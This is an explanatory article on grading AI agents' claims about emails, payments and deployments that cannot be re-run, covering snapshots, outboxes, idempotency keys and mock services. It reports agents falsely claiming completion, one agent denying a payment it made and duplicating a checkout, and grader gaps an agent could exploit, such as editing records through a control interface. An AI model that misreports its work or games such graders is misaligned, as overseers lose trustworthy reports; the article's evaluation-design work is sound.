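# Grading AI agents' claims about emails, payments and other actions that cannot be re-run

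## Why some agent actions cannot be checked by running them again

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a short structured instruction such as "refund this payment" with an amount and an order number. Software around the model carries out the call and returns a result, and the model then chooses its next step. The agent's environment is everything it can read or change, such as files, databases, web pages and mailboxes. A trajectory is the full record of the messages, tool calls and tool outputs in one run. At the end of a run, the agent usually reports to whoever set the task, making claims such as "I have fixed the bug" or "I have issued the refund".

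A program, a person, or a language model that reads the trajectory (an LLM judge) can grade the run. In testing, the score tells developers how well the agent works. In training, the score becomes the reward, which the model is trained to increase, so a grader that accepts false claims reinforces them. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a claim of completion that the actual state contradicts a "false success", and found it in nearly half of the failed runs in airline and retail customer-service tests.

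A grader can check some claims by re-execution, which means performing the action again and comparing the results. If a coding agent reports that the tests pass, the grader runs the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, uses this method. As Anthropic describes it, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. The agent's own report about the tests doesn't affect the score.

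*AgentMercury* (2026), a system that generates simulated businesses for agents to work in, extends the idea to whole workflows. Each business starts from a fixed state, and the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next one. Anyone who has the starting state, the rule for computing the next state and the list of actions can therefore rebuild the final state and score it again.

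Suppose an agent claims, "I refunded the customer and emailed them." The grader has the list of actions and little else. It does not have the starting state of the customer's bank account, and the outcome also depends on a card network and a spam filter. Sending the same calls again would be a second run, in a world that the first run may already have changed. Worse, if the claim was false, the repeat may make it true, because a grader that sends the refund call to check whether the refund went through may issue the refund itself.

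### Four obstacles

A refund or an email has an external effect, meaning a change in a system or person outside the environment the grader can inspect and reset. Four obstacles make it hard to re-run such an action. They often occur together, but removing one leaves the others in place.

Some actions cannot be undone. A grader can restore files after a test run, but once a customer has read an email, nobody can reverse that. Payments are only slightly easier to reverse. According to *Canceling a refund*, a help page from the payment processor Stripe, a business has a "very short window" to cancel a refund after sending it, and for card refunds a person must do this through Stripe's web control panel. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems use the term "output commit problem" for the general difficulty of releasing output that they cannot take back.

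The result may also be stored in someone else's system. A shop can give a grader access to its own database, but the customer's bank holds the account that the money should reach. Even if the shop can save and restore its own state, it cannot do the same for the bank's.

Repeating an action can also cost money or harm people. Every extra refund pays out real money. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a refund may also incur a fee, and the business does not get back the processing fee on the original sale. A second email confuses the person who receives it. Deploying a faulty program again takes the service down again. One repeat might be tolerable in a test, but training can involve thousands of runs.

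The remaining obstacle is that repeating an action may give a different result or double the effect. Engineers call an operation idempotent if performing it many times leaves the same result as performing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by two degrees is not. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, applies this distinction to web requests. GET, which reads data, and DELETE are idempotent, but POST, which programs commonly use to create something new, is not. If a POST request times out, it is unclear whether the server did the work or whether it is safe to try again. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes the same uncertainty when a connection drops halfway through an exchange. An agent in this position may sincerely report a failure when the action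 succeeded, or the reverse.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique value that the client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a retry. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a payment server that saves its first response to each key and returns it for every later request with that key, even if the response was an error.

If the agent has already sent a refund request, a grader can safely repeat it with the same idempotency key and parameters, but Stripe returns a stored copy of its first response, which contains no new information about the customer's bank account. If the agent never sent the request, the grader's retry issues the refund. Stripe may also delete keys once they are 24 hours old, after which it treats the same request as new. Idempotency keys are meant for clients that want an action to happen exactly once. To learn whether a refund happened,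 a grader does better to look it up than to request it again.

### Attempted, accepted, completed, lasting

In a record, "refunded" and "sent" can each cover several facts, so it helps to separate four levels of effect. An action is attempted when the agent makes the call, accepted when the service takes on the request, completed when the intended change has happened, and lasting when nothing later reverses it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, describes a chain of conditions between choosing a plausible action and verifying its outcome, and argues that an agent's fluent explanation verifies none of them. Database fields and transaction receipts can supply evidence independent of the agent's account, but it is easy to mistake evidence of one level for evidence of the next.

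The tool call in the trajectory shows that the agent tried to send an email. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auditing trajectories, describes the crudest error, in which the email tool returns a failure but the agent tells the user that the email went out. Anyone who reads the tool output can catch that. A mail server accepts a message by replying "250 OK". Under the standard for SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, this reply means that the server takes responsibility for delivering the message or relaying it onward (Klensin, 2008). Delivery can still fail. The server may be only a relay with no immediate access to the system that makes the final delivery, and the standard calls some later failures "unavoidable".

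If delivery fails after a server accepts an email, the server must send a failure notice, or bounce, to the return address. The test for a lasting email is therefore that no bounce arrives later. A late bounce means that the email was never delivered, not that a delivery was reversed, so the absence of a bounce is also evidence that the action was completed. This evidence is fairly weak because some servers in practice drop unwanted mail without telling the sender, as Klensin concedes.

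A card payment passes through authorisation, capture, settlement and then a period in which the customer can dispute it. At authorisation, the customer's bank approves the sum and sets it aside, but the shop has still only attempted to collect it. At capture, the shop claims the sum and the payment system accepts the claim. Settlement moves the money and completes the payment, which lasts unless the customer's bank pulls the money back after a dispute (a chargeback). An agent that reports "payment taken" after authorisation is wrong because capture and settlement have not happened yet. The mistake affects later steps, since Stripe cannot refund a payment that the shop has authorised but not captured, and the shop has to cancel it instead.

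For software deployment, the levels are that the command returned, the rollout finished, the service is healthy, and nobody rolled it back. The documentation of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, gives an example in which the command returns but the rollout doesn't finish. An operator switches a program to a new version that the servers cannot find, and the command prints "image updated". Kubernetes then creates five copies of the new version, but none becomes ready.

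A finished rollout is much better evidence, because Kubernetes marks a rollout complete only when every copy runs the latest version, all copies are available and no old copy is still running. But the mark stays if copies later become unavailable, which a separate field tracks, so a grader that reads only the rollout status would pass a service that failed a minute later. Even an available copy may give users wrong answers, and an operator who notices can restore the previous version with one command.

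Waiting longer strengthens the evidence for the last level in all three cases, but a training run cannot easily wait a month for each reward.

### A 40-dollar refund and an email

Suppose an online shop tells its agent to refund 40 dollars on an order and email the customer about it. The agent makes two tool calls and reports, "I have refunded the 40 dollars and emailed the customer."

A grader cannot safely check an agent's claim that it refunded 40 dollars through Stripe by running the refund again. Stripe allows several refunds on one charge as long as their total does not exceed the original amount. If the charge was 100 dollars and the first refund went through, the repeat pays the customer another 40. If the charge was exactly 40 dollars, the repeat fails when the first refund went through, which gives the grader some evidence for the claim. But if the first refund did not go through,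 the grader's repeat sends the money.

The response an agent receives may also show success before the action is complete. The sample response in Stripe's *Create a refund* already has the status "succeeded", but according to Stripe, the customer sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later, and a closed account or a problem with the card can still make the refund fail. The money then returns to the shop, which can take up to 30 days, and the status changes to "failed". For refunds that first require the customer's bank details, "succeeded" means that the refund is expected to arrive, according to the documentation. An agent that copies the status into its report is correct that the refund was accepted but is guessing that the customer will receive the money.

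A grader can also fail an agent that did its job. A refund soon after the purchase may take the form of a reversal, which removes the original charge from the customer's statement without adding a separate credit. A grader that searched the statement for a 40-dollar credit would not find one and would wrongly fail the agent.

The evidence for each step sits with different parties:

| Level | Refund | Email |
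|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The call in the trajectory and the logs of the shop's software | The call in the trajectory and the logs of the shop's software |
| Accepted | Stripe's record of the refund | The "250 OK" reply, in the log of the server that sent the message |
| Completed | The customer's statement, at the bank | The message in the customer's mailbox, at their mail provider |
| Lasting | Stripe's record, if it still shows no failure after 30 days | The mailbox at the return address, if no bounce has arrived |

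The agent sees at most the top two rows, and it sees the second only through what its tools return. The shop can get some evidence from the rows below. Stripe can often supply a reference number that the customer's bank can use to trace a card refund, though the number may take up to seven business days to arrive. For email, Moore (2003) specifies an SMTP extension that lets the sender request notice of successful delivery, failure, both or neither. A shop that wants confirmation of delivery has to request it when it sends the message.

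A single grader can easily require different levels of proof for two parts of the same task. In an illustrative refund task from Anthropic, the grader verifies the outcome of the refund by checking that the environment lists it as "processed". For the confirmation email, it verifies only the attempt, by looking for the tool call that sends the message. The "processed" entry is sufficient proof in a simulated shop, where no bank is involved, but in a real shop it records what the shop expects a bank to do.

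### Five approaches and where they part

Developers have five main ways to grade such a claim without repeating the action. One is to save the environment's state before and after the run and compare the two. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, does this for about 90 per cent of its tasks and holds back any action that would reach the outside world. A second is to replace Stripe and the mail server with mock services, which respond like the originals but move no money and send no email. A third is to let the agent use the real services with a test customer whose bank account and mailbox the grader controls. If the customer is real, the grader can check independent records that the payment processor, the mail server or another party keeps outside the agent's control. The last is to have a judge assess evidence the agent supplies, such as a summary, a screenshot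 or a saved receipt.

Defenders of these approaches disagree about whether an agent that succeeds with a mock service will also succeed with the real one, and whether agents recognise mocks and then act or report differently. They also disagree about how often agents falsely claim completion, which checks catch those claims, and what training should reward when no available check can show whether a claim is true.

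## The case for saving state and holding the action back

A grader could safely repeat a refund if it could first restore everything to its state before the refund. Often it could instead compare the state before the run with the state after it to see what changed. Neither check depends on the agent's report. This is a reason to keep as much of a task as possible inside an environment that the grader can save and restore, and to stop any action that would reach outside it.

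### What a snapshot saves

A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's state, and its contents depend on whether the software copies a database, a container or a virtual machine. A database snapshot holds the rows of every table at one moment, such as a shop's orders, refunds and customer notes. A container is an isolated group of programs with its own view of a machine's files. The common way to save one keeps the files but loses the running programs. A virtual-machine snapshot saves the memory of a whole simulated computer, including every running program, and needs a matching copy of the disk.

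*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that the saved copies of files and memory must come from the same moment. If a grader restores only the files, a running program still holds file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. Restoring only the memory causes the opposite mismatch. The same problem arises between machines. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the database changed. A grader comparing the local files with the database would then find a discrepancy that the agent didn't cause.

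Cost determines how often a developer can take snapshots. Dong and colleagues timed six methods on coding agents that repeatedly saved their environment and returned to earlier points:

| Method | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then re-run earlier commands | 313 ms | 14.2 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine with disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2.6 s |
| File copies with saved process memory | 568 ms | 610 ms |
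| CubeSandbox virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot. Between steps, the agents changed about 12 per cent of the process memory on average and 0.005 per cent of the files. DeltaBox also saves while the model is generating its next action, so the agent does not have to wait. In some systems, however, snapshots add overhead. *TideSand* (2026), a system for running many agents on one server, takes them only before tool calls long enough to justify that overhead.

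The slowest method in the table is also a problem for graders because it restores the environment by running the earlier commands again. If one of those commands sent an email, the email goes out a second time.

### Comparing before and after

The grader in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business software, saves the initial state, lets the agent work, and then lists every record that the run added, deleted or updated. The task's author writes conditions for that list, each of which specifies a type of change, a table, the required field values and the expected number of records. For the shop's refund, a condition might require exactly one new row in the refunds table, with the right order number and an amount of 40 dollars. The whole task scores zero if the run makes any change that the conditions do not cover, so an agent that issued the refund but also altered another customer's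 order would fail.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead compares the final database with a complete expected state in each of 507 business cases. This also catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. The benchmark adds other checks for requirements that leave no trace in a database, and an agent must pass every check.

The same comparison can be used to score the task and, separately, to check the agent's claim. An agent that does nothing and says so fails the task but makes a true claim. If an agent reports a refund but the refunds table has no new row, its claim is a false success. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a study of the damage agents do to databases, never treats the agent's account as evidence of what happened, but measures the account's accuracy as a separate result.

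The comparison software can itself be wrong, so before its trials the same study deliberately damaged each type of database and required the software to detect the damage. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader reset the agent's database, ran the reference solution to work out the correct answer, and left that solution's changes in place. Any later check would have examined the reference solution's work instead of the agent's. Scoring the same run twice and requiring the same verdict would have exposed the bug.

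A correct comparison of final states still misses changes that cancel out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) notes that two writes can restore the original value, although a list of events would show both. Suppose an agent marks the wrong order as refunded and then changes it back. The final state shows neither change, even if the shop's accounting software read the false entry in between. To catch such changes, the grader also needs a log of events.

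### Returning to the moment before an action

A grader with a snapshot from just before a tool call can test what the agent would have done if something had gone differently. It could restore the snapshot, replace the refund tool's success message with an error, and see whether the agent still reports that it issued the refund. It could also rerun a database change from the snapshot to check its effect without applying the change twice.

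Training uses saved state more heavily. Many methods run the same task several times from one starting state and compare the scores. Others branch from the middle of a run, so that the continuations differ only in what the agent does after the branch. Dong and colleagues could create up to 64 copies of a running environment at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy.

A fair comparison must also reset the agent's information to what it had at the saved point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's accumulated information, which a developer can always cut back, from the state of the world, which may not be reversible. Recovery tools are designed to keep some of that information. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its task with a summary of what went wrong. This helped agents finish long engineering tasks, but a grader comparing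 two independent choices would have to leave the summary out.

Restoring the state also does not reproduce the agent's choice. *ACRFence* (2026) found in its experiments that agents made different tool calls after a restore. To repeat a particular action, a grader should therefore replay the recorded call instead of asking the model to choose again.

### Why rollback stops at the boundary

All this works only for state that the grader can restore. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) calls everything else the outside world. A printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot take back money it has dispensed. This creates the output commit problem. Before a system releases output, it must ensure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. Otherwise it might return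 to a point before the withdrawal and have no record that the cash is gone.

If a grader restores a shop's database after the agent has emailed a customer, the database will show that nobody has contacted the customer, who still has the email. If the agent then continues from the restored state, it may send another. Idempotency keys, which let a payment service recognise a repeated request, give less protection with agents than with ordinary software. They work when the program repeats the same request, but *ACRFence* found that agents changed their calls and that the changed calls got past these duplicate checks.

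Current rollback systems for agents have the same limit. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores the files in the agent's workspace, but they state that it cannot undo network requests or calls to external services. It does avoid repeating those calls by taking the earlier results from a log. Many agent systems have no rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found one in only 27 of 435 works.

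### Grading the request before it leaves

The main solution is to delay the output. Software between the agent and the outside service holds each outgoing request in a queue, often called an outbox. The grader examines the queued request, then releases or discards it.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines an outbox with reversible local state. When the agent calls an email tool, Cordon stores the destination, the content, the approval status and a key that prevents duplicate sending. Changes to files go into a separate copy, which the agent can read but other programs cannot. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes and the waiting messages together. It then either makes the changes permanent and releases the messages, or discards both. Undoing the local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds.

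Checking all of an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to coworkers. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may leak the key. Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows around risks of this kind. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Defences modelled on existing tools prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The workflows were designed to contain such risks, so the result does not show how often they occur in ordinary work.

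In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested delayed release with a real message receiver. In 500 trials, a problem such as a failed tool or a late veto should have stopped a message from going out. Atomix let none of these messages escape, while a system that sent first and tried to compensate later let 400 escape, and one that restored a checkpoint and retried let 200 escape. In a separate control test, every system delivered all 500 valid messages. Two older designs matched Atomix's zero escapes once the researchers set them up to hold back email.

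These results depend on labelling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave Atomix the wrong label for an irreversible action, 300 of 500 invalid messages escaped. An outbox also cannot stop a request that reaches the internet by another route, so a grader that relies on an outbox has to block the agent's other connections.

The queue shows the order number and amount for the shop's refund, and the recipient and full text for the email. The grader can confirm that there is only one refund request, that the shop's rules allow it, and that the email mentions the same amount, 40 dollars. The queue provides excellent evidence of what the agent attempted, but no evidence that the payment processor would accept the refund, that the mail server would deliver the message, or that the money would reach the customer's bank.

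To learn any of that, the grader has to release the request, and it can't undo the request afterward. If it releases two requests, the refund may succeed and the email then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the tools cannot prevent such partial results unless the outside services support a joint commit. If the grader discards the requests, as it normally would in training, no refund happens. It can still score whether the agent asked for the right refund, but the claim "I have refunded the customer" is false however well the agent did its job.

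### Dry runs and compensating actions

Some services offer a dry run, which checks whether a request would succeed without carrying it out. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes as examples, and proposes that other services let users preview an agent's action this way. A dry run gives a grader slightly more evidence than a queue does, because the service applies its own rules to the request. But it only predicts whether the service will accept the request, and conditions may change before the real call. It cannot show that an email arrived or a payment settled.

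GoEX was an early proposal for undoing the actions of language-model agents. Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code beforehand, so they wanted to let agents act first, with an undo function and limits on the possible damage. For databases, GoEX can hold a transaction open until the user approves it, which makes the undo reliable but slows the system down. It can instead have the language model write a reverse operation, which lets other users keep working but may be wrong. GoEX first tests the reverse operation on a small artificial database.

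Email has no dependable undo, so GoEX falls back on "damage confinement". For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. This limits the harm, but it also prevents the action a grader wanted to test.

Reverse operations have a longer history in database research. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction, which can hold up many short ones, into a sequence of smaller transactions. Either all of them finish, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend what the completed ones did. For example, a travel agent that booked a hotel but then couldn't book the flight would cancel the hotel. But anyone who checked the hotel's availability in the meantime would have seen the booking, and the hotel may charge a cancellation fee.

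Planarian, a prototype by Guo and colleagues, uses compensation to extend snapshots to a remote database. Before each change, it saves the old values of the affected rows, then records which rows changed. To roll back, it reverses the changes, starting with the latest, and restores the agent's local files and programs. On 50 database tasks, this added 3 per cent to the completion time. But the remote part of the prototype handles only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. Planarian rejects any request it cannot compensate, so it would block an email.

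A refund returns the money but doesn't undo the payment's other effects. The shop still loses its processing fee, and the customer may have seen the charge and cancelled another purchase because of it. A grader that looks only at the amounts charged and refunded would miss both effects. Compensation is therefore more useful for cleaning up after a test than for proving that the test had no effect. However, making the payment and then refunding it does give the grader a real response from the service, which queuing or discarding the request cannot.

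### What the agent does without a reply

The obvious objection to a queue is that later steps often depend on the response to the queued action. If an agent must refund a customer and then email them the refund's reference number, it can't complete the email while the refund is queued, because the number doesn't exist yet. The grader also can't see how the agent would handle a declined refund, or whether it would send a second request after a timeout. In a long task, most of the work may come after the first queued action.

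A partial answer is to queue only the actions that cannot be reversed. In a holiday-booking example, Mohammadi and colleagues let the agent reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately, so it receives real confirmations. The system queues only the confirmation email and tells the agent so, then returns the outcome when the whole transaction ends. This works well for tasks that end with an email, because nothing else depends on the response, but less well for a refund in the middle of a task.

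The queue message also lets the grader test the agent's honesty. The agent has been told that the email is waiting, and the grader knows it has not gone out. If the agent reports "I have emailed the customer", the grader can show that the claim is false without outside evidence. An agent that passes this test may still overstate what happened when a real mail server accepts a message, since that response is easier to mistake for delivery.

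When later steps need a response, the best approach is to combine the queue with snapshots. The grader can save the environment when the agent requests the refund, then continue from that point several times with different responses. The response might be a reference number in one branch, a refusal in another, and a timeout in a third. The grader could then compare the agent's report with the response in each branch. A single call to the real service would test only one of these cases. But someone has to write the responses, which makes the queue a simple mock service, and the test is informative only if the real service would respond in similar ways.

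## The case for replacing outside services with mocks

Unlike a queue, a mock service can return a reference number, a refusal or an error as soon as the agent makes a call, so the agent can finish tasks that a queue would interrupt.

Mocks are most needed in training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, trained agents that operate software through its screen. A full run had 1,000 steps, each with 128 tasks and 16 attempts at every task. If every attempt sent one real email, the run would send about two million. A mock mail service sends nothing to real people, and the trainer can restore its mailbox before each attempt. Wang and colleagues argue that real websites are unsuitable for such training because logins, rate limits and state that nobody can reproduce prevent a trainer from setting up, inspecting or resetting them.

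A mock also lets the grader check a claim directly. A mock payment service has no bank behind it, so a refund exists as soon as the right row appears in the mock's database, and the grader can read that row.

Mocks are also cheap. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 1,040 test environments for 80 dollars. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents real calendar, email and notes applications. Each task cost 35 to 40 dollars to build, and the tasks ran one at a time to prevent conflicts.

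### Setting, reading and resetting the state

Coded services, which are ordinary programs with a database or similar store of records, are the easiest mocks to control. Wang and colleagues released 94 of them, modelled on well-known web applications for email, payments, online shops and other work. Language-model agents built them. One researched the original application and wrote a specification, a second wrote the code, and a third clicked through the result in a browser and reported departures from the specification. This process could miss a mistake in the specification itself.

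Each mock has a control interface for the trainer. In the mail application, a setup program first injects a starting state, such as an empty inbox, a few threads about a project deadline, or a large backlog, without changing the application's code. The agent then operates the application through the screen, and its actions change the stored records but contact no outside server. At the end, the scoring program requests the starting state, the current state and a list of every field that differs, with its old and new values. A reset command restores the default data.

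Every attempt has its own session number, so many agents can use one application without seeing each other's changes. The comparison also ignores fields that change when an agent merely looks at a page, such as the last-viewed time.

The scoring program also needs testing. In Wang and colleagues' system, one agent builds the starting state and an example finished state. Another agent writes the scoring program without seeing how the first one built them. The system accepts the task only if the finished state scores 1 and the starting state scores 0. An agent that does nothing and reports success therefore gets no reward.

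This protection depends on keeping the agent out of the control interface. Wang and colleagues serve that interface from the same web address as the application, so anyone who reuses their design should check that an agent cannot open the interface and edit the records directly.

### One payment from start to finish

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of 555 business tasks on services implemented in code, describes a run that shows why the final state matters. A customer, played by a language model, asks to pay 15.50 dollars through PayPal. The agent must take the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. The purchase earns 155 points, and the grader requires both that the agent report that number and that the customer's loyalty balance end at 155.

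The agent made all four calls successfully and correctly reported the 155 points. When the customer pressed it for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result. It later ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and raised the loyalty balance to 310.

The checks on the agent's calls, the order of those calls and the agent's report all passed. A language-model judge found no contradiction in the conversation, although the agent had denied a payment it had made. Only the check on the final balance marked the run as a failure. The log was the only proof that the denial was false, because the judge saw the conversation but not the tool results.

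The grader caught the duplicate because the task's author had included the loyalty balance in the fields to check. Only 200 of the 555 tasks check any part of the final state, and only 45 name records that must not change. Without such a check, the grader might miss a second payment. Even so, for four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined, grading only the agent's reply gave success rates 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher than using the full set of checks.

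### Which final states should pass

Under state-based grading, as Liang and colleagues define it, a run succeeds if it ends in any acceptable state. The agent sees the task and the starting environment, but not the target state or the program that checks it. Graders differ mainly in how they define acceptable states.

*τ²-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of customer-service conversations for airlines, shops and telephone companies. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the final database must exactly match the expected one, in which an order's status might be "refunded". An agent therefore fails this check if it leaves any extra change in place. Separate scores cover the agent's actions and what it tells the customer.

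An exact match is fair only if the task has one correct result. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that tasks in the original τ-bench were worded so that company policy allowed only one outcome. In the telephone tasks of τ²-Bench, the simulated customer can also use tools and change the shared state. The final database then includes changes from both, so a grader needs the log of calls to tell which ones the agent made.

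AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people for testing coding agents, uses programs to check the final state and look for collateral damage, according to Banerjee and colleagues. Such tests can accept several correct results and still fail an agent that changes something it should have left alone. The sample scoring program from Wang and colleagues is more lenient because it adds points for expected changes but deducts nothing for unexpected ones. An agent could send the right email, delete another and still get full marks unless someone had added a check for the deletion.

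### Replayed and invented replies

A second kind of mock replays recorded responses. A developer saves the real service's response to each request, and the mock returns it when an agent sends the same request. AgentRewind's log of earlier call results works this way. The responses are realistic because they came from the real service, and the same request always gets the same response.

A mock that replays recorded responses can answer only the requests that someone recorded. If the developer recorded a 40-dollar refund and the agent asks for 35 dollars, the mock has no matching response. A looser matching rule would return the 40-dollar receipt, and an agent that repeated it would make a false report because of the mock's error. A simple replay also doesn't keep account balances or mailboxes, so the grader can check which requests the agent sent but has no final state to inspect.

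The third kind of mock uses a language model to invent the replies. It is the most flexible kind because nobody has to write or record a service for each task. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 15,096 tasks this way, each with its own set of about four imaginary tools. One language model simulated both the tools and the user.

Invented replies can vary, which is a problem when training compares several attempts at one task. If the same request succeeds in one attempt and fails in another, the scores partly reflect luck. Lyu and colleagues therefore give the simulating model a list, for each task, of earlier tool calls and their replies. If the list contains a call equivalent to the new one, the model answers consistently with the earlier reply. Otherwise, it invents a reply and adds the call and reply to the list. After training, the list averages about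 30 entries, which is short enough to fit in the model's prompt.

This memory makes replies repeatable, but it does not track state. A lookup should return a different answer after a refund than before it, but the memory matches calls by tool and arguments, so a simulator that followed the rule literally would give the old answer both times. Attempts at the same task also share the memory. If one attempt issued a refund and then looked up the order, another attempt that had issued no refund could receive the stored answer "refunded". An agent that repeated this answer would be honestly reporting what its tool returned, and there would be no database to check the claim against.

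Lyu and colleagues therefore replace the state check with a judge, another language model that compares the trajectory with a list of subgoals, required questions to the user and forbidden actions. The reward is the average of the fraction of subgoals completed and the fraction of required questions asked, but it falls to zero if the agent does anything forbidden. This can teach an agent to follow a sensible procedure, but the judge can rely only on the invented replies to decide whether a step worked.

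| Kind of mock | What keeps the replies consistent | What the grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Coded service | One set of records behind all replies | The final records and the log of calls |
| Replayed responses | A saved response for each request | The requests the agent sent |
| Language-model replies | A memory of earlier calls and replies | The calls and the invented replies |

A simulated customer and a coded service can contradict each other. In another run from Banerjee and colleagues, the simulated customer invented a PIN that appeared nowhere in the task. The agent tried it 18 times against a coded service, which rejected it every time, and the run timed out. The agent had meanwhile found the order status the customer wanted but never reported it.

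### Are mocks a sufficient substitute?

Li and colleagues defend mocks most directly. An agent working with a service has to choose the right tool, fill in its parameters, recover from errors and coordinate several steps. They argue that these skills depend on the service's interface, not the software behind it. An agent that correctly sends an email through a mock with the same interface as Gmail has therefore shown the ability it would need for Gmail itself. They add that their grader makes few errors, that injected faults test how agents cope with unreliable services, and that scores stay consistent as the benchmark grows. They consider logins and changes to real interfaces over time the main remaining differences, and argue that neither affects the core skills.

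The argument from equal interfaces is reasonable when a mock carefully copies a service, but ClawEnvKit's mocks are not always meant to do so. When its library lacks a service, it has a language model design a "simplified" server with four to seven operations, all using POST requests. Even listing the tasks in the existing to-do service is a POST request. An agent using such a service can't show that it understands the difference between GET and POST, which matters for safe retries.

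Li and colleagues also acknowledge that real services have varying rate limits and replies that depend on outside events. They warn that an agent may score well by exploiting how predictable mocks are and then fail on real services. This warning is hard to reconcile with calling mocks sufficient.

The case for mocks is weaker still when the mocks are crude. Liang and colleagues criticise a benchmark that represents calendars and inboxes as files, because an agent that only writes files never runs into the permission and access errors of real applications. In their own tests, 95.4 per cent of failed runs included a missing, incomplete or misdirected change to an application. Some of those failures might not have occurred if the agent had only needed to write a file.

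To check the claim about grading errors, Li and colleagues looked for runs in which the agent made at least 10 tool calls but scored below 0.4. They found 52 and inspected each by hand. The agent had used a wrong parameter name in 43 runs, had not retried after an injected error in five, and had made other execution errors in four. None was a valid solution that the grader had wrongly rejected.

This is fairly good evidence that the grader rarely gives an agent a low score for solving a long task in an unusual way. But the inspection covered only low scores, so it would have missed any failed runs that the grader passed. Those errors are more serious when testing whether agents make false claims.

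In one of ClawEnvKit's examples, the agent must read a week's calendar, email every outside attendee and confirm whom it contacted. Automatic checks, which make up 60 per cent of the completion score, require the agent to list the events, search the contacts, send an email, and mention the right events and attendees in its report. An agent that emailed one person and claimed to have emailed everyone could pass all of these checks.

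A language-model judge determines the other 40 per cent of the completion score. It receives a summary of the calls, so it might detect the lie and award nothing. Completion makes up 80 per cent of the total score and recovery from errors the other 20. If the agent broke no safety rule and recovered from every fault, it would still score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, which is above ClawEnvKit's default threshold of 0.5 for a solved task.

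### Faults that a mock can inject

Mocks let a grader make a service fail on demand and see what the agent does and reports. ClawEnvKit interferes with a quarter of POST requests. Of these, 35 per cent return a "too many requests" error, 35 per cent return a server error, and 30 per cent succeed after a delay of two to four seconds. It counts an agent as having recovered from an error if the agent successfully repeats the action within the next five log entries.

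Every model in the published results scored 100 per cent for recovery, so the measure did not distinguish between them. The perfect scores seem inconsistent with the five inspected runs that failed because the agent did not retry. Either the recovery measure missed those failures or there were too few to affect the rounded averages.

ClawEnvKit's faults are also the easier kind to handle. Retrying is usually right after a "too many requests" error, but it can refund a customer twice if the connection drops after the service has issued the refund. ClawEnvKit's list of faults does not include this case, and its recovery score rewards retrying.

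A coded mock could easily test how an agent handles a refund that succeeds without a reply. The mock would add the refund to its database and withhold the reply, and the grader would check for a second refund and read the agent's report. An agent that looks up the refund can truthfully report that it went through, but one that cannot look it up should report that it does not know. Mocks are especially useful here because real services rarely produce this failure on request.

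The argument from consistent scores is the weakest. Li and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that every model's results on their 1,040-task benchmark and a 104-task version differ by less than 2 per cent. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 43.6 on the large version and 51.4 on the small one, and several other models also differed by more than two points. Even a perfect match would be little evidence about real services, because both versions use the same mocks.

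Li and colleagues' case therefore supports using mocks to test whether an agent chooses suitable actions and describes their results truthfully. Experiments that compare mocks with real services are needed to show whether success on one carries over to the other.

### A mock refund and a real one

Most mocks also simplify what it means for an action to succeed. In a simple mock, a refund is complete once the service accepts it, whereas a real refund can still fail after that. The reports "I submitted the refund" and "the customer has the money" then match the same database row, and a grader that reads only that row will accept either. Training on such a mock could teach an agent to make the stronger claim, which may be false with a real bank.

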